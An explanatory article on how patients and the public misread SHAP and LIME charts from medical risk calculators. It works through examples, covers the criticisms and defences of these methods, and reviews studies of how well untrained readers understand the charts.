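# Why patients and the public misread SHAP explanations, and what has been tried to make them clear

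## What do SHAP and LIME outputs show?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction from a computer model. In medicine the prediction is usually a risk, such as a 26% chance that a person has a certain disease. Both methods assign numbers to the facts about the person that the model used, and software shows those numbers in a chart as reasons for the percentage. Such methods are called feature attribution methods. Researchers made SHAP and LIME for people who build and check models, but patients and the public now see the charts too and often misread them.

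*Development of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a free web calculator, offered to clinicians and patients, that estimates the probability of a stiff aorta, the body's main artery. Users enter seven values: age, body mass index, average blood pressure, fasting blood glucose, HDL ("good") cholesterol, a measure of kidney filtration and the level of a liver enzyme. For an example user aged 41, the calculator returned a probability of 26%, a statement that the risk was low, a SHAP chart and a LIME chart.

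The percentage comes from a predictive model, a procedure that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm to tune theirs on the records of 182 people whose arteries they had also measured directly. A feature is a piece of information that a model uses, such as age or blood glucose. Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. With a points score, for example, a doctor can see that age added two points and smoking added one. The aorta calculator uses XGBoost, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so nobody can follow its calculations by eye.

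SHAP and LIME work out how a finished model's prediction changes when its inputs change, without altering the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, classes both methods as "post-hoc", because they explain a prediction after the model has made it, and "model-agnostic", because they work with any model. The primer also warns that the results describe associations the model has learned, which may not be causes of disease.

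### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP divides the difference between a baseline prediction and the patient's prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%. The five extra points break down into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares the patient's risk to a debt, with each feature responsible for some of the points owed.

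Dividing a prediction among features is easy if each feature always adds the same number of points, but harder if one feature's effect depends on another. An invented model with two features, age and smoking, predicts a risk of 10% for a younger non-smoker, 14% for a younger smoker, 20% for an older non-smoker and 30% for an older smoker. With the younger non-smoker as the baseline, the older smoker's risk is 20 percentage points higher. Smoking could account for 4 of those points, its effect among younger people, or 10, its effect among older people, and both figures describe the model correctly.

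SHAP starts from the baseline prediction, adds the older smoker's features one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each feature changes the prediction across those orders.

| Order | Step for smoking | Step for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first, then age | 10% to 14%: 4 points | 14% to 30%: 16 points | 20 points |
| Age first, then smoking | 20% to 30%: 10 points | 10% to 20%: 10 points | 20 points |
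| Average (SHAP value) | 7 points | 13 points | 20 points |

The SHAP values are 7 points for smoking and 13 for age, which add up to the 20-point difference. The 7 is an average of two steps, and smoking on its own doesn't make a difference of exactly 7 points for anyone in this model.

The averaging rule is much older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first carried it over to machine-learning models in 2010. It became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its present name and general form. In slightly simplified notation the formula is:

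$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$. $f(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ have the patient's values. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front weights that change by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. (The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.) The sum covers every possible $S$.

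The smoking example has only two groups to consider, the empty one and the one containing age. Each has a weight of 1/2, so the value for smoking is ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 20) = 7. The amount of calculation grows quickly as features are added. Seven features, as in the aorta calculator, can enter in 5,040 orders. A model with 32 features has more than four billion groups of features, which is why software usually estimates SHAP values from a sample. For models made of decision trees, *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a version of SHAP that uses the structure of the trees to get exact values with a reasonable amount of computation.

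SHAP averages over orders, although simpler rules exist, because only Shapley's rule satisfies three properties that Lundberg and Lee require. They proved this for all methods that explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. First, the starting value and the features' numbers must add up to the model's prediction. Second, an absent feature must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall.

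The proof does not specify what it means to leave a feature out. A model that uses age cannot run without a value for it. In the smoking example, leaving out a feature meant using the younger non-smoker's value for it, so the baseline was the model's prediction for that reference person. More often, the baseline is the model's average prediction over a reference group, and leaving out a feature means averaging over the values it takes in that group.

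This choice changes the numbers. Suppose the four kinds of people in the example are equally common. The average prediction is then 18.5%. Among smokers it is 22%, and among older people it is 25%. The older smoker's 30% risk is now 11.5 points above the baseline, and the same averaging over orders gives 4.25 points to smoking and 7.25 to age. Smoking's value has fallen from 7 points to 4.25 even though the model, the person and the predicted risk are unchanged, so a SHAP value can be interpreted only together with its baseline.

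### How to read the charts

The bar chart is the simplest of SHAP's standard plots. The guide to SHAP's *bar plot* shows that a chart for one person has one bar per feature, with the person's own value for that feature in grey beside its name. Positive bars run to the right and negative ones to the left. For the older smoker, with the younger non-smoker as baseline, the chart would have a bar of 13 points for age and one of 7 for smoking. Given the SHAP values of many people, the same command draws a similar-looking chart that averages the size of each feature's SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus signs. This second chart ranks features by their overall importance to the model, but it doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

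In a waterfall plot, each bar begins where the one below it ends. The lowest bar starts from the baseline, labelled E[f(X)], where f is the model, X is the people in the reference group, and E means "expected value", or average. The top bar ends at f(x), the prediction for one person. In SHAP's default colours, red bars raise the prediction and blue bars lower it. The older smoker's plot would start at 10%, climb to 17% with the bar for smoking, and reach 30% with the bar for age. The 17% is an artefact of the averaging, since the model gives nobody that prediction. When there are more than ten rows, the software merges the features with the smallest effects into one row.

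For XGBoost models that sort people into two classes, the numbers along the axis of a SHAP plot are in log-odds by default, not percentages. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and anything lower becomes negative. *Interactive Diabetes Risk Prediction Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2025) presents a dashboard with a waterfall plot that runs from a baseline of 1.393 to a prediction of 2.27, or from about 80% to about 91%. Another increase of the same size in log-odds would raise the person's risk only to about 96%, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in risk. Zhou and colleagues show two real cases on this scale, at −5.6 and 3.3. Few people would guess that these numbers correspond to risks of about 0.4% and 96%.

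The force plot puts everything on a single line. Its starting point, called the "base value" in SHAP's reference page, is the baseline that the waterfall plot labels E[f(X)]. Red arrows come in from the left and blue arrows from the right, and they meet at f(x). *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the visual metaphor as pushing. In the primer's example of a patient at 15%, the two features that raise the risk would form a red band six points long, from 9% to 15%, and the medications would form a blue band one point long, from 15% to 16%. The base value of 10% would lie inside the red band, so it is a mistake to read the plot as though the prediction started at the left end.

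Colours vary from one tool to the next. *Development of an online prediction tool for immunotherapy-related adverse events* uses yellow for features that raise the risk and purple for features that lower it in its force and waterfall plots. In *Machine Learning Approach on Predictive Model Establishment for In-Hospital Mortality*, which presents a web tool for heart-attack patients, red stands for a higher risk of death in the text but for better survival in the figure caption.

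The beeswarm plot summarises many patients at once, with a row for each feature and a dot for each patient in every row. A dot's horizontal position is that patient's SHAP value, so dots to the right of zero are patients whose prediction the feature raised. In SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, colour shows whether the patient's value for the feature is high (red) or low (blue). A red dot on the left is a patient whose high value lowered the prediction, as with good kidney filtration in the aorta model. Someone who has just learned from a waterfall plot that red means "raises the risk" has to unlearn that to read a beeswarm plot. Patients also can't find themselves in the plot, because the dots aren't labelled with names.

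### How LIME works

LIME, which came before SHAP, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly for people similar to the patient, rather than dividing up a gap as SHAP does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. The software first creates many artificial cases by randomly altering the patient's data, and runs the original model on each of them. It then gives more weight to the cases that most resemble the patient. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted cases. A linear model is a sum in which each feature adds a fixed amount, called its coefficient, and these coefficients are the explanation.

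In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the patient, $z$ is an artificial case, $f(z)$ is the original model's prediction for $z$, and $D$ is the distance between $x$ and $z$. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights decrease with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in $g$, because a list of hundreds would be too long to understand.

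The same procedure can be applied to the smoking example, using one artificial case of each of the four kinds. The older smoker gets a weight of 1, each person who differs in one feature gets 1/2, and the younger non-smoker, who differs in both, gets 1/4. The best-fitting linear model then adds 8 points for smoking and 14 for age, a total of 22, although the true difference between the older smoker and the younger non-smoker is 20. The totals differ because no plain sum can reproduce all four predictions, so LIME uses the linear model that fits best near the patient. That model predicts 29.3% for the older smoker instead of 30%, and 7.3% for the younger non-smoker instead of 10%. If the weights fall off faster, to 1/10 and 1/100, the coefficients become 9.5 for smoking and 15.5 for age.

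SHAP's values always add up to the model's prediction, while LIME's add up to the prediction of its own small linear stand-in model, which is generally different. But Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure returns exactly the SHAP values when it uses a particular set of weights. Those weights are infinite for the baseline and for the patient, which forces the stand-in model to match the original model's predictions for both. In the example, the values for smoking and age must therefore add up to exactly 20 points, and the best fit to the two remaining cases is 7 and 13.

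SHAP and LIME can give quite different explanations of the same prediction on real data. Padmanabhan and colleagues used both to explain the prediction for a low-risk heart patient. In SHAP, the type of chest pain lowered the risk most, at −0.15, or 15 percentage points. LIME gave chest pain type only −0.02, and its largest risk-lowering feature was the absence of chest pain during exercise, at −0.13. Both methods showed that a flat ST slope, a feature of the patient's heart tracing, raised the risk (by 0.14 in SHAP and 0.19 in LIME). The charts can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Collaris and colleagues describe a LIME coefficient as closer to a sensitivity, the rate at which the prediction changes when the feature changes, whereas a SHAP value is a share of a total. LIME also generates its artificial cases at random, so a second run can produce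 a different explanation for the same patient.

LIME's output is usually a bar chart, with features that support the prediction on one side and features that count against it on the other. Software often converts measurements into ranges. In the aorta calculator, for example, the two features that most supported "Not sick" were a fasting glucose of 4.80 or less and an age between 34.5 and 51.

### From model builders to patients

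The 2016 LIME paper opens with a medical example in which a doctor reads the explanation. A model predicts flu, LIME marks sneezing and headache in green as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue in red as evidence against it, and the doctor decides whether to trust the prediction. Red therefore marks evidence against the diagnosis, which is nearly the reverse of SHAP's convention. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people without machine-learning expertise for some of their tests. In one, online workers compared two programs for sorting texts about religion and picked the one that would do better in the real world. Another test showed 27 graduate students who knew some machine learning a deliberately bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the students trusted it before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The people in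 all these examples were checking a model rather than reading a prediction about their own health.

Lundberg and Lee likewise had in mind users of complex models that "even experts struggle to interpret". Their paper includes a test with the public, but it used no charts. They told 30 people about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided $5 of prize money among three men, whose winnings depended on the best score any of them got. The answers matched SHAP's way of sharing credit better than that of rival methods. This is evidence that the rule seems fair to people who understand the model, but the test did not examine whether a patient can read a waterfall plot. An early medical application was also meant for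 professionals. The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes Prescience, a system by Lundberg and colleagues that warns anaesthetists during surgery that a patient's oxygen may fall, and lists the risk factors behind the warning.

Since then the charts have spread by several routes, including tools made for the public. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) presents a portal where people upload a file of their own health data, including laboratory results and genetic information. The portal shows their predicted diabetes risk next to the population average, with a waterfall chart of how the model got from the average to their prediction, and lets them change the values for age, weight and smoking status. *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026) presents explanations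 of diabetes risk on a phone, and the 2025 diabetes dashboard with the log-odds axis is intended for "end-users" as well as clinicians and public health workers.

Other tools are for professionals, and patients see the chart only if the clinician shows it to them. A clinician enters 32 values into the heart-attack tool with the contradictory colours, which then draws a force plot. *Development and validation of an interpretable stacking-based risk model* provides interactive force and waterfall plots for lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment.

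The two groups are hard to separate because many research teams put their calculators on the open web. *Identifying past-year self-reported suicidality in outpatients with somatic symptom disorder* gives the web address of a calculator that estimates whether a person has been suicidal in the past year and draws a personal waterfall plot on request, though its makers provide it for research and education until other teams' data confirm that it works.

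## What do readers wrongly infer from a SHAP value?

In the invented model of age and smoking, the older smoker has a predicted risk of 30%. With the younger non-smoker, whose risk is 10%, as the baseline, a SHAP chart would show +7 points for smoking and +13 for age. Both numbers are correct, but readers can easily draw false conclusions from them. Some of these conclusions come from how the software displays the numbers, but redrawing the chart wouldn't prevent the others, because the numbers don't contain the information readers are looking for.

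### "If I stop smoking, my risk will fall by 7 points"

If someone changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the model and leaves the age alone, the prediction drops from 30% to 20%, a fall of 10 points rather than 7. The SHAP value is 7 because it averages this 10-point difference with the 4-point difference that smoking makes for a younger person, but the patient can't become younger. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any particular action, because the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions it averages.

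Readers can even get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Suppose that in another model a drug raises a younger person's predicted risk from 10% to 18% but lowers an older person's from 20% to 16%. Take an older patient on the drug, with a younger untreated person as the baseline. Adding the drug changes the prediction by +8 points at the younger age and −4 points at the older age, and the drug's SHAP value is the average, +2. The patient sees a red bar next to the drug, yet stopping it would raise the prediction from 16% to 20%.

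Even when a model has only one feature, readers may wrongly infer from a positive SHAP value that increasing the feature would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a SHAP value of +2 for that person. Someone who wanted a higher score might well try to increase x, but 2 is the highest the model can give, and any change in x would lower the score.

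Plotting many patients' SHAP values together doesn't remove the problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor using a model of heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a patient of 43 and zero for one of 53, and the doctor concludes that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at an older age. That conclusion is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature adds an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age seem to rise with age among patients similar to the one being assessed, but that patient's prediction falls as age increases. The SHAP values of the other features also change with age, which a plot for age alone doesn't show.

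*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two models can give a feature the same SHAP value even though one model's prediction rises when the feature increases and the other's falls. This holds if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, and it also applies to similar methods whose numbers add up to the gap between prediction and baseline. A reader who has only the SHAP value therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a guess at which way the prediction would move. This happens because the values must account for the whole gap, so they depend on how the model treats people quite unlike the patient.

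That is a worst-case result, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used SHAP values to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output. In almost all the tests, these inferences were close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables.

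These results do not cover every medical calculator. The theorem excludes linear models and features with only a few possible values, such as a yes-or-no answer about smoking. The experiments used neural networks, whereas the aorta calculator, for example, uses decision trees. In any case, Bilodeau and colleagues advise entering a changed value into the model to see how the prediction would change.

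### "Then my risk will fall by 10 points"

The corrected figure accurately describes the model, but the patient still can't count on quitting smoking to lower their risk by that much. A risk model learns from the records of many different people. The 10 points are the difference in predicted risk between older smokers and older non-smokers, who may also differ in diet, income or drinking. The calculation doesn't track what happens when one person gives up cigarettes.

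Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated the problem with simulated patients, which let them decide what caused the disease. Smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease, and older age raised the risk too. Diabetes also caused kidney disease, and it led doctors to prescribe insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys. The team trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. The model predicted well. Given one patient with kidney disease and one without, it gave the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80% of the time.

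The model's SHAP values were still a poor guide to the causes. Smoking ranked last because blood pressure already supplied nearly all the information it could add. Insulin ranked first because it stood in for the missing diabetes variable. Age had the wrong sign, with being older lowering the predicted risk, because the data covered only people in hospital, and older people are often there for some other reason. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the insulin bar would endanger their health and do nothing to help their kidneys.

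*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a related example in which a measurement depends on both diabetes and a second factor. High values of the second factor get negative Shapley values because they offer another reason for a high measurement, not because the factor protects against diabetes.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, contains a similar warning. It describes a model that predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. Customers who report more bugs get higher predictions because the people who most need the product use it more and report more of its faults, which doesn't mean that adding bugs would increase renewals. SHAP values can match real causal effects when a feature is independent of the other features and of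 any unmeasured influence on the outcome, but Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon outside experiments.

Carriero and colleagues point out that this objection applies just as much to a simple score that anyone can follow, if the score is based on associations in data.

### "Smoking accounts for 7/30 of my risk"

The values of 7 and 13 add up to 20, the difference between the 30% prediction and the 10% baseline. SHAP doesn't divide the baseline among the features, so smoking accounts for 7/20 of the difference between this patient and the younger non-smoker, rather than 7/30.

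Reading the bars as fractions of the total is even stranger when some are negative. In the primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues, a patient's risk is 5 points above average: +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. As shares of those 5 points, these are 40%, 80% and −20%.

Even 7/20 depends on a convention. Resetting smoking alone lowers the older smoker's prediction by 10 points, and resetting age alone lowers it by 16, from 30% to 14%. These reductions add up to 26 points, but the whole difference is only 20. The surplus of 6 is extra risk that the model predicts for people who are both older and smokers, and the model doesn't determine how to divide it between the two features. Subtracting the 6 points from each reduction leaves 4 for smoking and 10 for age. SHAP then gives half of the 6 to each feature, so smoking gets 4 + 3 = 7 points and age gets 10 + 3 = 13.

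In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model multiplies together independent features that each have an average of zero. Every feature then gets the same SHAP value, whatever its size, which can look odd. With inputs of 1 and 10, the prediction is 10 and each input gets 5.

### "My age doesn't matter"

If the software compares the patient with an older non-smoker, smoking gets 10 points and age gets 0. The patient might conclude that the model ignores age, but a younger smoker's prediction is 16 points lower. Age gets zero here only because the patient and the baseline person are equally old. The same patient, with the same 30% prediction, could see any of these charts:

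| Baseline | Baseline risk | SHAP value for smoking | SHAP value for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger non-smoker | 10% | 7 | 13 |
| Younger smoker | 14% | 0 | 16 |
| Average of all four kinds of people | 18.5% | 4.25 | 7.25 |
| Older non-smoker | 20% | 10 | 0 |

Most charts use an average as the baseline, so a value near zero often means that the patient is close to average on that feature. The formula for a linear model makes this plain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as:

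$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the amount the model adds for each unit of the feature, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the average value. If a model adds half a point for each year of age and the average age is 50, age has a SHAP value of 0 for a 50-year-old and +10 for a 70-year-old, even though each year of age adds the same amount to both predictions.

An average baseline is also an odd thing for patients to compare themselves with. Kumar and colleagues observe that it may not match any possible case, and nobody in the invented model has the baseline predicted risk of 18.5%. A patient who asks why their risk is so high may well be comparing themselves with a healthy friend of the same age.

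A SHAP value can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. If the drug in the earlier example added 4 points for younger people instead of 8, its two steps would be +4 and −4 and its SHAP value would be zero, but stopping it would still raise the older patient's prediction by 4 points. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature can be relevant to a prediction, in a formal sense, and have an exact Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant feature has a larger one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends such examples to models that predict a continuous quantity. Professionals also misread zeros, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival result.

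### "Every +1 means the same"

On a log-odds axis, a SHAP value of +1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the percentage depends on the starting point. It raises a 10% risk to about 23%, a 50% risk to about 73%, and a 90% risk to about 96%.

On this scale the older smoker's chart would show +0.46 for smoking and +0.89 for age. A patient could easily take 0.46 to mean 46%, or about half a percentage point. There is also no single correct way to convert it to percentage points. Starting from the baseline of 10%, +0.46 raises the risk by 5 points, to 15%. As the last step before 30%, it starts from about 21% and adds nearly 9 points. If a designer relabelled the axis of a waterfall plot in percentages, the order of the bars would determine how much smoking seemed to matter.

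Log-odds values are common in clinical work. *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection* (Jiang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used them for a model of infection in slow-healing wounds and converted them to probabilities when needed. Calculating the SHAP values directly from the predicted percentages, as in the invented model, is cleaner because the bars then add up in percentage points.

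### "A small bar means an unimportant factor"

A feature's bar can be small because another feature carries the same information. Suppose that a nicotine test is added to the invented model and always agrees with the patient's answer about smoking. Everyone's prediction stays the same, but with the average of all four kinds of people as the baseline, one version of SHAP now gives smoking 2 points instead of 4.25. The test also gets 2 points, and age rises from 7.25 to 7.5. Kumar and colleagues derived the general rule for such duplicates and note that their two values need not add up to the single feature's original value.

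These numbers come from the conditional (or observational) version of SHAP. When it leaves a feature out, it averages over people who match the patient on the remaining features. The nicotine test then gets credit for what it reveals about smoking, even if the model never uses the test. The interventional version fills in the missing features without regard to the remaining ones. Here, a feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero, so smoking would keep its 4.25 points if the model used only the patient's answer and would get nothing if the model used only the test. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in medical records.

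Chen and colleagues found the effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't one of the model's inputs, but the conditional version of SHAP still gave it some importance and gave the real inputs relatively less.

The interventional version avoids this, but it has to run the model on combinations that can't occur, such as a person whose weight has changed while their height and body mass index have not. The model was not trained on such people, and Kumar and colleagues object that its predictions for them affect the SHAP values of real patients.

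Neither version can change which features the model learned to use in training. Dillon and colleagues explain that XGBoost favours simple models, so it may rely on one of several correlated features and neglect the rest, including the actual cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Patients therefore shouldn't rely too much on the order of bars for related features, such as waist size and body mass index.

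### "The chart shows that the prediction is right"

The bars would add up to 30% even if the model were wrong, but the matching total makes the prediction look as if someone has checked it. Suppose only 15 in every 100 people like the older smoker turn out to have the disease. The chart would still show +7 and +13 and end at 30%, because once the model exists, SHAP uses its predictions, not the patients' outcomes.

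The chart doesn't show how uncertain the 30% is, and the bars may also be unstable. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, patients who closely resemble each other and are nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, which nobody could tell from one patient's chart.

Readers may wrongly infer that a prediction is correct because the reasons for it sound sensible. In the kidney simulation, the model predicted well although its bars for age pointed the wrong way. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the SHAP values of their wound model matched clinical reasoning and could support communication and shared decisions. The evidence that the model predicts well comes from a separate test on 300 patients at a second hospital, where it gave an infected patient a higher risk than an uninfected one 85.5% of the time. A model that doubled everyone's risk could have equally sensible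 bars. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### The case for SHAP

SHAP's defenders accept many of these examples but don't regard them as faults. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) separate a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. They need to claim only that entering a different value changes the output, which is a separate question from whether smoking causes disease. On this view, 7 points is the correct answer to the narrow question of how to divide the 20 points fairly between two inputs when neither has to come first. Janzing and colleagues defend only the interventional version of SHAP. In their example, two inputs always have the same value and the model uses just one of them,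 but the conditional version gives half the credit to the unused one.

Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, responded to Kumar and colleagues by arguing that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a bank's model to loan applicants. Using real loan data, they reset each applicant's features to the average in the order of their SHAP values, and the predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional values. The conditional version did better in a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined the response to a drug, where the aim was to learn about biology and the particular model didn't matter.

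The loan test used a logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale. In a linear model, if the baseline is the average, resetting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly that feature's interventional SHAP value. The patient's first sentence would be true of such a model if the baseline were a non-smoker and "my risk" meant the model's output in log-odds. It is false for the older smoker because age and smoking interact.

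Some critics also want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) calls the flaws of current SHAP scores critical but proposes a new definition of the scores.

The defence is convincing for people checking a model, who want to know what it did with its inputs. Patients more often want to know what made them ill or what they could do about it, so a correct account of what the model did doesn't help them much. Carriero and colleagues similarly say that SHAP can describe how a model works but isn't a sound basis for advice to patients.

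### Which errors a better chart could prevent

The log-odds error comes largely from the chart, and a designer can remove it by working in percentage points from the start. The 7/30 error comes partly from the chart too, because SHAP's standard plots reduce the baseline to a small label. Drawing the first 10 points as a separate block would make it harder to see smoking as a slice of the whole 30. A caption such as "compared with a non-smoker of your age" would at least tell the patient why age has no bar.

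Redesigning the chart would not fix the other errors. Readers can't work out from 7 and 13 that the prediction would fall by 10 points if the patient were a non-smoker, so someone has to run the model again. Learning what stopping smoking does to the body requires studies of people who stopped, and checking whether 30% is accurate requires comparing predictions with outcomes. A chart could merge smoking and the nicotine test into one bar, but somebody would have to decide which features belong together, and the merged bar would come to 4 points, not the original 4.25. Warnings beside the chart can discourage a false conclusion, but they can't supply the missing number. A clearer chart might even strengthen the first error, because a patient who easily reads "smoking: +7 points" could reasonably expect stopping to take 7 points off.

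## How well do untrained people read these charts?

Untrained people can usually find the longest bar in a SHAP chart. They do much worse on questions about which way a feature moved the prediction, what two bars add up to, or what the number on a bar means. When the chart doesn't contain the answer to a question, most of them answer it anyway. These findings come from a few experiments that recruited online volunteers, students and data scientists, but no patients.

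Researchers measure objective comprehension with questions that have right and wrong answers, and perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand, usually on a rating scale. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that earlier studies used. Several only asked for an opinion, such as whether a bar plot of feature contributions was easy to interpret. Another study asked which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, and those answers can be marked right or wrong. The two measures don't always agree, so a chart that people rate highly may still mislead them.

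### Bars, signs and sums

Collaris and colleagues tested SHAP's three standard charts for a single prediction in two online experiments with 546 people in all. In the first, 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, studied a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston. The model used 12 features, including the number of rooms, the crime rate and the tax rate. Each participant saw one house explained with a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot, and then the other with a different chart from the three.

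Nine questions followed each chart. Two basic ones were about size, such as which feature contributed most to the predicted price. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative impact. The other three were about additivity, the rule that SHAP values add up. One of these required simple addition to find the combined effect of two features.

The published results are regression coefficients in log-odds. For a typical participant, they convert to the following percentages of correct answers:

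| Chart | Basic | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Someone guessing would score 25% on a question with four options and one right answer, and less where they had to tick several boxes. Participants scored higher than that, so they learned something from the charts, but even graduates got only about half the answers right on direction and additivity.

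The waterfall plot is meant to show how the bars add up, but its lead over the bar chart on additivity questions was not statistically significant. People did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart on basic and additivity questions, and took longer over the basic ones. The force plot's disadvantage appeared mainly when it was the first chart a person saw. People who saw it second had already practised on a bar chart or a waterfall plot, which may have taught them how to read it. Collaris and colleagues also point out that the force plot runs horizontally while the other two stack their bars vertically, so the layout could explain the worse results as much as the idea of features pushing against each other. They recommend avoiding force plots and, more tentatively, using bar charts.

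Flaws in the test may explain some of the lost marks. One additivity question asked for a minimal set of features that would put the price above a certain figure, and many people seem to have missed the word "minimal". Without that condition, 52% would have been right. The question also seems to treat a running total of bars as a prediction. A running total, such as the 17% in the older smoker's waterfall plot, is not a prediction, so someone who understood SHAP very well could have lost marks.

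The second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested fixes for what looked like obvious design faults. The waterfall plot now ran from top to bottom instead of bottom to top, and the force plot now put the features that raised the price on the right, where other charts put them. Neither change produced a notable improvement. Scores on the basic questions were a little lower than before for every chart, including the unchanged bar chart, so the drop probably reflects the new participants. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller this time, but the evidence for a real improvement was weak.

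### What the percentages mean

A reader can find the longest bar in a chart without knowing what its number measures. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested these two skills separately in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They recruited 99 members of the public online and 69 medical students at UK universities. Each participant read about four invented patients whose symptoms might mean stomach or gullet cancer. Each patient's cancer risk came from QCancer, an algorithm that estimates it from symptoms and risk factors.

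One of the patients is Joyce, a 65-year-old who smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, finds it hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk at 31.9%. The baseline for the explanations is a healthy 40-year-old non-smoking woman.

Every participant saw SHAP charts for two patients. For the other two, they saw the results of a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the prediction changes. For the older smoker in the invented model, Occlusion-1 would give 10 points to smoking and 16 to age. Half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and half as a list of short sentences. All the explanations came with a note on how to read the percentages.

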